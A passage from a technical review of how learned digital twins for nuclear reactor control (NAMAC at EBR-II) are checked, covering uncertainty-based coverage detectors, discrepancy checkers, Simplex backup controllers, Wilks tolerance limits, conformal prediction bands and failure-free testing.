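With the original thresholds, the detector accepted 978 of 8,129 uncovered points, or 12%. About a quarter of the predictions it accepted were wrong by the criterion then in use. After tuning, it accepted three wrong predictions, but most of this apparent improvement in safety came from a change in the definition of "wrong".

Wang and colleagues changed the error threshold first. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen uncovered point has a higher σ than a randomly chosen covered one. They tried error thresholds from 0.1 to 10 °C and chose 1.5 °C, where the AUROC was close to 1. The detector accepted the same 3,968 predictions as before, but now all of them counted as good.

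Every accepted prediction must therefore have been within 1.5 °C of the GOTHIC value from the start, including the 978 false positives. An error of that size would rarely matter to a controller. In NAMAC's 2020 demonstration, for example, the forecast margin was 20.9 °C. The original detector was thus much safer than its error rate suggested.

Raising the uncertainty threshold made the detector less strict. It increased the number of false positives from zero to three but reduced the number of false negatives from 1,805 to 86. To choose this threshold, Wang and colleagues minimised the cost

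C = 3 × (false positives) + 1 × (false negatives)

which falls from 1,805 to 95 in this step. The weights reflect their view that a false positive is more harmful.

Weighting false positives three times as heavily as false negatives is still lenient for a reactor. If a prediction has a probability p of being wrong, the expected penalty is 3p for accepting it and 1 − p for rejecting it, so accepting it is better whenever p is below 25%. Few operators would accept a one-in-four chance of being wrong if a false positive can lead to damaged fuel and a false negative to an unnecessary shutdown.

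The ratio made little difference to this result, though. When Wang and colleagues limited the uncertainty threshold to values found in the training data, the best setting gave no false positives and 1,554 false negatives. The looser setting avoided 1,468 of those false negatives but gave three false positives. The stricter setting would have been better only if a false positive were more than about 489 times as bad as a false negative.

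The best threshold was far above any σ in the training data, because the ten networks agreed very closely on those data. Wang and colleagues advise caution with such a threshold. A designer can't tune it with the training data alone and also needs simulated examples of states those data don't cover.

The methods also differed more than their results at the original uncertainty thresholds suggested. After tuning, the ensemble without learned variance accepted 163 predictions with errors above 2 °C, and Langevin sampling accepted 219. Langevin sampling had already accepted 188 such predictions at its original threshold, so even before tuning, not all the methods were as safe as the best ensemble.

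### How much the trial shows

Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same 14 transients they used for evaluation. The three false positives are therefore the best result they could get on those data, and new transients would probably produce more. A fair test would use transients that played no part in choosing the thresholds. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such thresholds, also needs calibration data kept out of training.

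The AUROC stayed close to 1 for error thresholds from 1.5 °C up to the highest value tested. The ensemble's disagreement therefore separated good predictions from bad ones well across a wide range of definitions of "bad", which is better evidence than a single pair of tuned thresholds.

The number of points also exaggerates the amount of evidence. The 11,578 points came from only 14 transients, an average of 827 each. Neighbouring points in a transient are nearly the same, so if the detector handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next correctly too. Even if a detector made no mistakes in 14 independent transients, the 95% confidence bound would allow failures in up to 19% of similar transients.

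All 14 were also variations on one accident, in which a pump slows down and another may compensate. The trial showed that the detector could recognise more severe or less well-controlled versions of a familiar failure. It did not include a leak or a blocked fuel channel, so it gives no direct evidence about new kinds of accident.

The evidence for all four measures is similarly limited because Nam Dinh of North Carolina State University co-wrote all four main papers, and each uses a simulated loss of flow in EBR-II. Wang and colleagues compared three uncertainty methods with one another, but not with KL divergence, time warping or LADDR. They list distance-based and density-based methods as future work. A useful independent comparison would run all the detectors on the same transients, including whole accident types missing from the training data.

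*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a detector for ships that combines recurrent networks with autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and a poor reconstruction suggests that an input is unlike the training data. The same design could be tried on a reactor, but success on ships would be weak evidence that it can detect a reactor accident.

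### How ten networks can agree and be wrong

Networks disagree outside their training data only if training allows their predictions to differ there. Networks with the same structure may all extrapolate in the same way, as could happen in the earlier coolant-flow example, where the model was trained only on flows above 60%.

Suppose ten networks all fit the data well, and the slopes of their lines at 60% flow have a standard deviation of 5%. At 40% flow, their predictions would have a standard deviation (σ) of 2.8 °C and an average error of 28 °C. At 20% flow, σ would only double, to 5.6 °C, while the error would be about eight times as large, at 222 °C. With an uncertainty threshold of 5 °C, the detector would accept the prediction at 30% flow, where σ is 4.2 °C and the error is 83 °C.

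A threshold of 1 °C would work well in this example, because it would reject everything below about 53% flow, and the error at 53% is still under 3 °C. But if the slopes varied by only 1%, σ would not reach 1 °C until the flow had fallen to 24%. The right threshold depends on how much the networks vary outside the training data, and those data contain little information about that.

Combining different kinds of network in an ensemble can help. At 30% flow, a ReLU network might predict 250 °C while a tanh network that had levelled off predicted 167 °C. Both predictions would be far below the true value of 333 °C, but their σ of about 42 °C would reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues kept the structure and inputs fixed within each ensemble and state that they did not consider the uncertainty from either choice.

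Different networks cannot make up for a missing measurement. If a blocked fuel channel hardly changes the sensor readings, the networks will probably all estimate a normal fuel temperature.

### A gap that no input-based check can detect

The same argument applies to a gap between the simulator and the plant. Two hypothetical reactors give identical sensor readings, but the fuel is exactly as hot as GOTHIC calculates in one and 30 °C hotter in the other. A detector that uses only the readings and the training data must give both reactors the same score, so no threshold can make it accept the twin's estimate for the first reactor and reject it for the second.

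This holds for all four measures, because KL divergence and time warping also compare readings with stored data. It holds even when LADDR includes the fuel temperature, because the twin estimates that temperature from the same readings.

Wang and colleagues state that they treated the GOTHIC results as true. They cite a comparison with two tests at EBR-II, in which GOTHIC agreed well with the measured reactor power, pump flows and sodium temperatures at the core outlet. These measurements do not include the peak fuel temperature, which is what the twin estimates and where a hidden gap between the simulation and the reactor would do most harm. Detecting such a gap requires other information, such as a temperature measured inside a specially instrumented fuel element.

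If the gap also affects the measured temperatures, the detector may respond to it. But real readings would then always differ slightly from the simulations, and the detector could reject good predictions during normal operation. An engineer might raise the threshold until these rejections stopped, which would also make the detector accept more of the states that the training data do not cover.

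## 2020 to 2026: what the controller does when it doubts a prediction

After rejecting a twin's prediction, a controller can shut the reactor down or hand over to a simpler controller. NAMAC's discrepancy checker issued a shutdown command if the plant did not follow the forecast. The checker went through three versions between 2020 and 2024.

### An estimate checked against a forecast

In the 2020 version, the checker compared the fuel temperature from the diagnosis twin with the peak forecast by the prognosis twin, and ordered a SCRAM if the gap exceeded a limit. Lin and colleagues did not state the limit. They switched the checker off for their tests on faster pump failures, so the results don't show how many of NAMAC's dangerous recommendations it would have caught.

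The rule needs some interpretation, because this prognosis twin predicted only the peak temperature of the whole transient. Fuel at its normal 606 °C is 58 °C below a predicted peak of 664 °C, but that gap doesn't mean the prediction is wrong. The checker would have to ignore temperatures below the predicted peak, at least until the fuel had peaked. It could therefore detect a prediction that was too low only once the fuel became hotter than the predicted peak.

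A more serious weakness, mentioned earlier, is that the "observed" fuel temperature is also a twin's output. If T is the true fuel temperature at the moment of the check, then

diagnosed temperature = T + d₂

forecast temperature = T + d₁ + p

gap = d₂ − d₁ − p

where d₂ is the diagnosis error at the check, d₁ is the error that the forecast inherited from the earlier diagnosis, and p is the prognosis twin's own error. The true temperature cancels. If the diagnosis is equally wrong both times and the prognosis twin adds no error, the gap is zero, however large the diagnosis error is.

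For example, suppose the diagnosis was 13 °C too low throughout, the size of the largest error in the 2020 demonstration. If the whole error carried over into the forecast and the fuel peaked at 690 °C, the forecast and the diagnosis would both give a peak of 677 °C. The checker would find no discrepancy, and the fuel would seem to be 8 °C below its 685 °C limit when it was 5 °C above it.

Errors from different sources can also cancel. A forecast that is 10 °C too low goes unnoticed if the diagnosis has meanwhile drifted 10 °C low. This need not be rare, because both twins learned from the same GOTHIC simulations, and a failure that those simulations didn't cover could push both in the same direction.

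### Adding a measured quantity

By 2021, the prognosis twin could forecast the whole course of a transient, so Lin and colleagues could compare it with the plant moment by moment. They also added the reactor's power, which sensors measure directly. For each quantity, the checker calculated

ζ = √[(1/N) Σ (forecast − observed)²] / normal value

over the N readings so far, and ordered a SCRAM if ζ was above 10%. They chose 10% for demonstration purposes. In their main demonstration, both quantities stayed far below it:

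| | Core power | Peak fuel temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy at 100 seconds | 0.60% (0.36 MW) | 0.48% (2.9 °C) |
| Discrepancy at 200 seconds | 0.88% (0.54 MW) | 0.43% (2.6 °C) |
| Limit | 10% (6 MW) | 10% (60.6 °C) |

The checker's error limit is far too loose for the fuel temperature. Suppose the twin forecasts that the fuel will stay at its normal temperature, but the fuel heats steadily to the 685 °C safety limit. The final error is 79 °C, yet the checker does nothing because the averaged error is only 46 °C, or 7.5%. On the same steady rise, it would order a SCRAM only at about 711 °C.

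Power is a better signal for this reactor. In the database that supplied the training data, power varied by 12% on average and fuel temperature by only 2%. EBR-II lowers its own power as it heats up, so a core that was hotter than forecast would probably produce less power than forecast. The error in this comparison doesn't cancel, because the observed value comes from an instrument instead of a twin. Lin and colleagues could have added other measured quantities, such as core flow and the temperature of the sodium leaving the core, but a blocked fuel channel might hardly change any of them.

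Only three of the 46 pump failures described earlier exceeded the 10% limit, all with a rapid and total loss of torque. The paper uses the same symbol for both discrepancies here, so it is unclear whether the temperature or the power was over the limit. Lin and colleagues also describe the rule inconsistently. In one place, the reactor keeps running if either discrepancy is below 10%, but in others, it SCRAMs if either is above 10%. Under the first rule, a large error in power would not stop the reactor as long as the fuel temperature discrepancy stayed below 10%.

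These results don't give a detection rate, because Lin and colleagues did not report which of the 46 recommendations led to unsafe fuel temperatures. The three alarms did occur among the most violent failures, as they should. But about a third of the scores used to rank the actions were too inaccurate, so with only three alarms the checker would have missed most of the poor rankings. Many of those were probably harmless, since a badly ranked action can still be safe.

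### Snapshots and a coverage rule

Wang, Dinh and Lin (2024), in *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, changed the checker in two ways. First, it compares the forecast with the plant at a single moment instead of averaging over time, which reveals a sudden departure much sooner. Suppose a forecast is exact for 70 seconds, and then its error grows by 2 °C per second for ten seconds. The error at the end is 20 °C, but the 2021 formula gives an average of only 4.1 °C over the 80 seconds.

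The disadvantage of a snapshot is that it doesn't average out noise. The recurrent diagnosis twin of 2021 was very sensitive to noise in one sensor, so checking a snapshot against a tight limit could cause frequent false alarms. Averaging over a few seconds might be a reasonable compromise.

The second change added a coverage check, which uses disagreement between trained networks to estimate whether the plant's state falls within the training data. If the diagnosis twin fails this check when its estimate is needed, the checker treats the discrepancy as too large and triggers a SCRAM. This removes part of the circularity, because the checker no longer compares a forecast with a suspect estimate. The coverage check still cannot detect errors in GOTHIC.

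The system also checks the diagnosis twin's coverage before making a recommendation. If that twin doesn't cover the current conditions, the system searches a collection of twins for another. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would always find a suitable one, but it might not in a new kind of accident. The prognosis twin has no coverage check of its own in this version, so forecast errors become apparent only after the action has begun.

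Wang and colleagues estimate that about 99% of the diagnoses the coverage check accepts are good, but that figure depends on how often the plant is in an uncovered state. Suppose the check accepts 98.5% of good diagnoses and 1% of bad ones. If good and bad diagnoses are equally common, 99% of the accepted ones are good. The check matters most in accidents far from the training data, where 95% of diagnoses might be bad. In that case, only 84% of the accepted ones are good.

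Experts still set the limits on the discrepancies by judgement. Wang and colleagues assigned a probability of 0.9 to each limit being set properly, the lowest they gave any assumption, and they name better limits as the priority for future work. They also assumed that the system could reliably detect a failed sensor, but NAMAC had no way to do this.

### How soon the alarm has to come

All three versions compare the forecast with the plant after the action has been chosen, so a SCRAM has to work from whatever state the plant has reached by then. The fuel also keeps heating between the alarm and the moment when the shutdown takes effect. For the SCRAM to succeed,

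forecast peak + X + rτ < safety limit

where X is the largest discrepancy the checker tolerates, r is the rate at which the fuel heats up, and τ is the time from the alarm until the temperature stops rising.

Most of these numbers come from the 2020 demonstration, which had a forecast margin of 20.9 °C and an average heating rate of about 1.7 °C per second without any action. If a SCRAM took five seconds to stop the rise, the fuel would heat by another 8.5 °C after the alarm, so X would have to be below 12.4 °C. But X can't be much smaller than that. If the forecast had been 8.6 °C too low instead of too high, an X below 8.6 °C would have caused an unnecessary SCRAM.

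This leaves a range of about 4 °C for the limit, in a case that the training data covered. The range disappears if the fuel heats at 3 °C per second, because X would have to be below 5.9 °C. It also disappears if the diagnosis is 13 °C too low, because the checker would detect every excess 13 °C late. Requiring an operator to confirm the SCRAM would increase τ. Lin and colleagues describe the checker both as alerting the operator and as sending the SCRAM signal itself, and in their simulation nobody had to approve the SCRAM.

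The timing in the 2021 demonstration was much slower:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The first pump begins to fail |
| 20 seconds | NAMAC makes its recommendation |
| 68 seconds | The second pump begins to speed up |
| 100 seconds | First discrepancy check |
| 200 seconds | Second discrepancy check |

The first check came 90 seconds after the failure began. In the 2020 demonstration, without intervention, the fuel temperature peaked above its limit after 53.5 seconds. These times come from different reactor models, so they are not strictly comparable, but a check that late could easily miss the chance to prevent damage. In the three worst pump failures, the pump lost all torque within ten seconds.

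Checking more often would add little computing time, since the twins run almost instantly. Lin and colleagues could also have had the checker compare the first part of the forecast with the plant before the action began, because NAMAC made its forecast 48 seconds before the second pump was due to speed up. They did not do this. The 2020 recommendation left no time for such a check because it called for full speed immediately.

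### Looking for the cause

An emergency shutdown (SCRAM) is a poor response to a fault such as a drifting thermometer. Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues list several other responses to an alarm in *Uncertainty quantification and runtime monitoring using environment-aware digital twins*, including maintenance, recalibrating the twin and searching for the root cause. Their example is a farm vehicle whose wheel friction has changed through wear. The owner can lubricate the joints, retune the speed controller or update the model, but updating the model invalidates every route already planned with the old one.

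Woodcock and colleagues also show how to choose a limit more carefully than NAMAC chose its 10%. They simulated the vehicle 100 times with random errors in its sensors and controls, and recorded how far and for how long it strayed beyond a boundary 0.1 metres from its intended line. This gives engineers a range of deviations to expect from noise alone. While the vehicle runs, a monitor measures the actual noise and warns the user if it differs too much from the simulated noise, because the limits would then be based on a false assumption. Engineers could use the same method for a reactor, but Woodcock and colleagues tested it only on simulated data from a simple vehicle.

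*Explainable discrepancy checker and diagnosis for digital Twin-based supervisory control system* (2026) describes a tool that Idaho National Laboratory built to look automatically for the cause when a twin's predictions don't match measurements. While engineers develop a twin, an automated process records each version's settings, sources of uncertainty and results. The tool learns which sources of uncertainty tend to accompany which errors. During operation, it compares predictions with measurements, attributes any discrepancy to its most likely sources and recommends changes to the twin's parameters or configuration.

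The laboratory first tried the tool on a synthetic temperature-control problem, then on a virtual model of a heat-delivery system. It reports a smaller mismatch between predictions and measurements and more robust control. These results are useful, but in a virtual system the developers decide what can go wrong. A tool that learns from correlations can probably recognise only the causes that varied during development. If the plant had a leak that the developers had not included, the tool might attribute the errors to whichever cause in its training data produced the most similar ones.

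Attributing a discrepancy to the wrong cause can be worse than leaving it unexplained. Suppose a flowmeter drifts until it reads 10% too high, and the tool attributes the mismatch with the twin's prediction to extra flow from the pump. If an engineer updates the twin to match the reading, the discrepancy disappears. The controller then slows the pump until the meter reads 100%, when the true flow is only 91%. In the earlier coolant-flow example, the temperature rise across the core at full power would increase from 100 to 110 °C. An independent heat balance would expose the mistake, so it would be wise to require one before accepting any update.

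*Using generative AI to implement the discrepancy checker* presents a preliminary feasibility study of using a GPT language model as the checker in NAMAC, and states that such a checker would need extensive testing and reliability analysis. It might explain alarms in plain language, but it would be another learned model whose errors someone would have to detect.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

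A more general way to limit the harm from a learned controller is what engineers often call a Simplex architecture. The system switches between the learned controller, which runs the plant most of the time, and a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify. To verify the backup, engineers show that it can keep the plant within its limits from every state in a known region, provided that certain assumptions about the plant are true.

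That region is smaller than the set of safe states. Fuel at 684 °C and rising is still below a limit of 685 °C, but no controller can stop it from crossing the limit. The switch therefore has to act while the backup can still succeed. In a simplified case, with only one temperature to consider, the learned controller may stay in charge as long as

T + r(Δ + τ) < safety limit

where T is the present temperature, r is now the fastest possible heating rate, Δ is the time between checks and τ is the time the backup needs to stop the rise.

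If the limit is 685 °C, the temperature rises by 3 °C per second and the backup needs five seconds, checking every second would allow the learned controller to operate up to 667 °C. Checking every ten seconds would lower this to 640 °C. If the checks were more than about 21 seconds apart, the learned controller could not operate even at the normal 606 °C. If the temperature is estimated and the estimate could be 13 °C too low, the maximum with checks every second would fall from 667 °C to 654 °C.

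Because the condition in this design contains no forecast, the learned controller can be badly wrong without endangering the plant, as long as the switch and the backup work. Engineers need only an upper bound on how fast the fuel can heat up, which is easier to establish than an accurate prediction of its temperature.

But the bound still comes from a model of the plant, and it has to include the effects of the worst action the learned controller could take. If a blocked channel made the fuel heat at 6 °C per second, the switch in this example would act too late. Engineers can reduce that risk by choosing a more pessimistic bound, but the controller will then hand over to the backup more often. The backup can also fail if the accident disables something it needs, such as the power supply to a pump it must speed up to restore cooling.

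For a reactor, the obvious backup is a SCRAM, or emergency shutdown, because it needs only the control rods to enter the core and something to remove the heat from radioactive decay, which is initially 6% or 7% of full power. A less drastic backup might lower the power and hold the pumps at settings that engineers had analysed beforehand. The plant could then keep running while the engineers investigated, but they would have to verify those settings for many more conditions.

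### The cost of stopping

If the checker's limits are too strict, it will shut the plant down unnecessarily. A 1,000-megawatt power station that stops for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output. Each emergency shutdown (SCRAM) also cools hot metal quickly, and repeated heating and cooling can eventually crack it. Frequent false alarms might lead operators to ignore the checker or switch it off.

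Frequent checks can cause unnecessary shutdowns even when the error rate is very low. A checker that runs once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so if one in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the plant will shut down unnecessarily about five times a year. In the 2023 coverage tests, even the best ensemble rejected 1.5% of good predictions after tuning. At that rate, a checker that ordered a SCRAM for every uncovered state would stop the plant after about 67 minutes on average. Those tests used pump failures at the edge of the training data, so normal operation should produce far fewer rejections, but nobody has shown that the rate would be low enough.

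One way to reduce false alarms is to require two checks to agree, much as a reactor protection system requires agreement between two of its four channels. If each check gave a false alarm once in 1,000 times and their errors were independent, both would give one at the same time only once in a million. Two twins trained on the same simulations would not have independent errors, so one twin and one direct measurement might be a better pair. The disadvantage of requiring agreement is that a real accident might trigger only one check.

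Shutting down some process plants is itself dangerous. A heat-producing chemical reaction can continue after the feed stops, and if the shutdown also stops the stirrer or the cooling, the temperature can rise uncontrollably. Molten glass or metal can solidify in the equipment when the heating goes off, and the salt in a molten salt reactor can freeze in its pipes. When the plant restarts, it passes through temperatures and flows that may be rare in a twin's training data.

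The backup for such a plant has to bring it to a state where it can safely remain. For the chemical reactor, this might mean closing the feed valve while the stirrer and cooling keep running. The right order of steps can depend on how much unreacted material is in the vessel, which the plant may have no sensor to measure. If a diagnosis twin estimates that amount, the backup depends on the same model whose failure it is meant to protect against.

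## Statistical bounds on error and the conditions they need

Experts used judgement to set most of the limits described so far, including the 10% discrepancy at which NAMAC ordered a SCRAM. Statistical methods can replace part of that judgement with a calculation. Wilks's tolerance limits bound the results of simulations, conformal prediction puts a band around a forecast, and failure-free testing bounds how often a system fails. All three methods assume that the sampled cases represent those the plant will produce, which is usually false once the plant leaves its simulated training data.

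### The largest of 59 simulations

Safety analysts traditionally simulated a deliberately unfavourable accident and argued that any real one would be milder. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, attention has since moved to "best estimate" calculations, which model the physics as accurately as possible and add an uncertainty band. Many analysts calculate that band with a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) reports that the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the formula to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

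The analyst gives each uncertain input, such as the initial power or the rate at which a pump slows, a probability distribution. The analyst then draws a random value for every input, runs the system code and repeats this n times. Each run has a 95% chance of staying below the 95th percentile of all possible results, so all n runs stay below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. Otherwise, the largest result lies above the 95th percentile and is a valid upper limit for 95% of outcomes. The confidence in that limit is

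1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of results. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with established regulation. Covering 99% of outcomes with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

Using so few runs makes the limit imprecise. On average, the largest of 59 results lies at the 98.3rd percentile, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that the method tends to over-predict the 95th percentile substantially. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the analysis may well give a higher limit. For two sets of 59 runs, the chance of this is one half, because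 the highest of all 118 results is equally likely to be in either set. An analyst who disliked one limit could therefore run another 59 cases and quite possibly get a lower one. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) concludes that the method is neither repeatable nor objective.

Pál and Makai also give the formula for several outputs. If the analyst needs limits on both fuel and cladding temperature, the number of runs rises from 59 to 93.

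An engineer can apply the same formula to a learned twin by running the twin and the code on 59 random transients and taking the largest error. The result holds only for the distribution from which those transients were drawn. Suppose the engineer assumes that 3% of pump failures are complete seizures and that these heat the fuel most. A valid temperature limit can then lie below the temperature reached in every seizure, because it has to cover only 95% of outcomes. If wear at the real plant raises the share of seizures to 20%, the same limit covers at most 80% of failures. NAMAC's first database is an extreme case because its 1,024 transients amount to a sample of one pump failure.

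The formula also omits errors in the code, so the limit does not account for differences between the simulator and the plant. Analysts can include some of this error by varying uncertain coefficients in the physics equations, but only for physics that the code contains.

### A band built from past errors

Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any trained model to put a band around its output. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) reported no known use of the method in nuclear engineering. Within about a year, researchers had applied it to several reactor quantities. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026), for example, applied it to the swelling of irradiated metal.

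To use it on a twin, an engineer sets aside n calibration transients that played no part in training. For each one, the engineer records a single error, such as the largest gap at any moment between the forecast and the true fuel temperature. The half-width of the band is then the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of misses the engineer will tolerate. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this rank for whole trajectories.

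With 99 calibration transients and α = 5%, k is 95. If the next transient comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. If that calibration error is 12 °C, a band of ±12 °C around the forecast has a 95% chance of containing the whole next transient. A controller with a limit of 685 °C would then accept an action only if the forecast peak was below 673 °C.

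The argument requires the new transient to be exchangeable with the calibration ones, meaning that shuffling them all would not change their joint probability. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) interprets this condition as a formal version of "a stable and in-control process". The assumption is reasonable during normal operation but poor during an accident that nobody simulated. It also fails if the calibration transients are simulated and the real plant differs from the simulator.

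Even when the condition holds, the 95% coverage is an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which predicts the heat flux at which boiling water stops cooling a surface properly, gives the distribution of the coverage obtained from a single set. With 99 transients, about one set in 20 produces a band that covers less than 91% of new cases. To be 95% confident of covering 95% of new cases, as in Wilks's method, the engineer would have to use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th.

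The 95% is also an average over easy and hard cases. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) tested 95% bands on three problems outside reactor engineering. In one problem, the bands contained the true value at 98.6% of locations on average, but at only 1.1% of locations in the worst of the 359 test samples.

A common improvement is to divide each calibration error by u(x), an estimate of that case's difficulty, then multiply the resulting threshold by u(x) for the new case. This widens the band for cases estimated to be harder. According to *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne, 2026), the current version of *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) does this for reactor flows,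 using the disagreement among networks as u(x). The weakness described earlier remains, because networks that agree on a wrong answer will produce a narrow band around it.

Nichols and colleagues trained separate networks to predict u(x) for models of how nuclei in reactor fuel absorb and scatter neutrons. They used 1,500 of their 10,000 simulations for validation and calibration, and set coverage targets of 95% and 99%. A conformal guarantee limits how often errors exceed the band but not by how much, and in a reactor the size of a rare error may matter more than its frequency. For their least accurate model at the 95% target, the worst error fell from 44 times the half-width of the band to 3.6 times. For their most accurate model, it was still 196 times the half-width. Nichols and colleagues leave open whether their method would stay useful for data unlike the training set.

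### Why thousands of readings can count as 14

The coverage trial by Wang and colleagues used 14 transients. If each counts as one calibration case, the highest coverage that can be guaranteed with a finite band is 14/15, or 93.3%, with the band set by the largest of the 14 errors. A 95% guarantee would require a 15th error, which doesn't exist, so the band would have to be infinitely wide. A finite band needs at least 19 transients for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

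Counting the trial's 11,578 readings as separate calibration cases does not remove this limit, because readings from one transient share a pump failure and so are not exchangeable with readings from a new one. The formula would still give a finite 95% band, set by the 11,001st smallest error, but without the coverage guarantee. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) instead treats each complete output function as one calibration case, however strongly the values within it depend on one another.

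*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared two ways of calibrating predictions of remaining life for NASA's simulated turbofan engines, with a target coverage of 95%. Standard conformal bands calibrated on whole engines covered 96% of readings from new engines. Bands calibrated on randomly picked readings were about a quarter narrower and covered 90%, falling to 78% in the worst range of remaining life. Some of those randomly picked readings came from engines used to train the model, so the calibration errors were too small.

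In *Data-Driven Generator Transient Prediction for Digital Twin Decision Support*, Sadeghi, Miller and colleagues (2026) calibrated a twin on measurements from a real 180-kilowatt generator instead of simulated data. The twin forecasts voltage and frequency after a planned load change. The calibration data had 60,000 readings but only 48 load changes. In a separate run with 96 load changes, the twin's prediction bands contained both voltage and frequency at 90.17% of moments, against a target of 90%. Coverage was only 83.12% for load changes in which active power fell and reactive power rose. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to too little calibration data for that type of change.

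Their 90% figure applies to individual moments, so in principle every transient could leave the band for a tenth of its length. That would be of little use to an operator who needs the voltage to stay within limits throughout. A 90% band for whole transients would need at least nine calibration events of each type, and the 48 events averaged 12 per type. The test also stayed within the same range of loads on the same machine, so it provides little evidence about a damaged generator or a different one.

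### Bands under changed conditions

Lawal and colleagues also tested the effect of changing conditions on seven engineering datasets, at three levels of difficulty: new data from the same conditions, data that overlapped the old conditions but favoured one end of them, and data from conditions with little or no overlap or from a new regime. For a power plant, the hardest level meant training on the coolest 75% of hours and predicting output in the hottest 25%. The methods used at most about 600 readings per dataset for calibration and aimed for 95% coverage.

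| Conformal method | Same conditions | Overlapping conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Width from predicted quantiles | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Width from a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Weighted, where it gave a band | 96% | 95% | 88% |

The Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, did best of the methods that always gave a band. But the width of its bands averaged two-thirds of the quantity's full range, which is too wide for most decisions. Coverage did not collapse for turbofans with a new type of fault, where the constant-width bands still covered 94%, although the method did not guarantee this.

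The weighted version gives each case a weight w(x), its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones, so calibration cases more typical of the new conditions count more. The threshold is the smallest error for which the calibration cases up to that error hold 95% of the total weight, where the total includes the new case's weight. If 99 calibration transients have a weight of 1 each and the new transient has a weight above 5.2, the new one holds more than 5% of the total. The calibration transients then hold less than 95% even when all of them are counted, so the method gives no finite band.

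The weighted method often declined to give a band for states outside its training data, which is the right response. It gave no band for 95% of the hot hours at the power plant, and its bands contained the true value in 93% of the rest. For a ship's gas turbine at speeds above the training range, it gave no band at all. But it can still give a band when it shouldn't. On concrete older than any in the training data, it gave bands for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those bands contained the true value.

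Weights correct only for a change in how often each kind of input occurs. If the same input leads to different outputs in the simulator and the plant, but each kind of input occurs about as often in both, every weight stays close to 1 and the difference is not corrected.

Another option is to assume a maximum size for the change and widen the band accordingly. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does this, with a safety override that takes control if the worst trajectory within the band would break a requirement. In the simplest case, the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the calibration data and the plant. Coverage then falls by at most ε, so the engineer can aim for 95% plus ε to keep 95% coverage. With 99 transients and ε = 3%, that means using the 98th smallest error. With ε = 5%, the engineer would need to aim for 100%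 coverage, which requires an infinite band. Someone also has to justify ε, which can't be estimated from the calibration data for an accident they don't contain.

An adaptive version makes no assumption about the change and adjusts the band as results arrive. After each forecast, it updates the tolerated miss rate:

new α = old α + γ × (5% − miss)

where miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the band and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next band, and a success raises it by 0.05 points. Whatever the plant does, the average miss rate approaches 5% over a long enough run.

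That average is a much stronger guarantee over a year of operation than during a single accident. A twin that makes a forecast every minute makes 525,600 a year, and a 5% miss rate allows 26,280 misses. Missing every minute of a three-hour accident would add 180 misses, or 0.03 percentage points of the annual rate. Six misses in a row would push α from 5% to below zero and make the band infinite, but that would take six minutes, and in NAMAC's 2020 demonstration the fuel temperature peaked in under a minute. The update also requires the true value after each forecast, so it cannot work for a diagnosis twin whose target no sensor measures.

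A controller's own actions can break exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing the safety margins may invalidate a guarantee, because the controller then acts differently and produces different errors. Choosing among forecasts causes a related problem. If a controller compares 50 actions, and the true temperature for each independently has a 5% chance of falling outside its forecast band, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. The twin is also more likely to have underestimated the temperature for the action with the lowest forecast than for the others. Real forecasts for one plant are not independent, but an engineer should still calibrate on the actions the controller chooses, not on random ones.

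### How many successes prove safety

Failure-free testing asks only whether a system worked. For a twin, a trial could be one transient and a failure could be an unsafe action that the twin judged safe. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

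p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table shows how many trials this requires. The computing times assume 6.3 minutes per simulation on one processor core, as in the SAM example at the start.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 31 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 13 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 131 days |
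| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 36 years |

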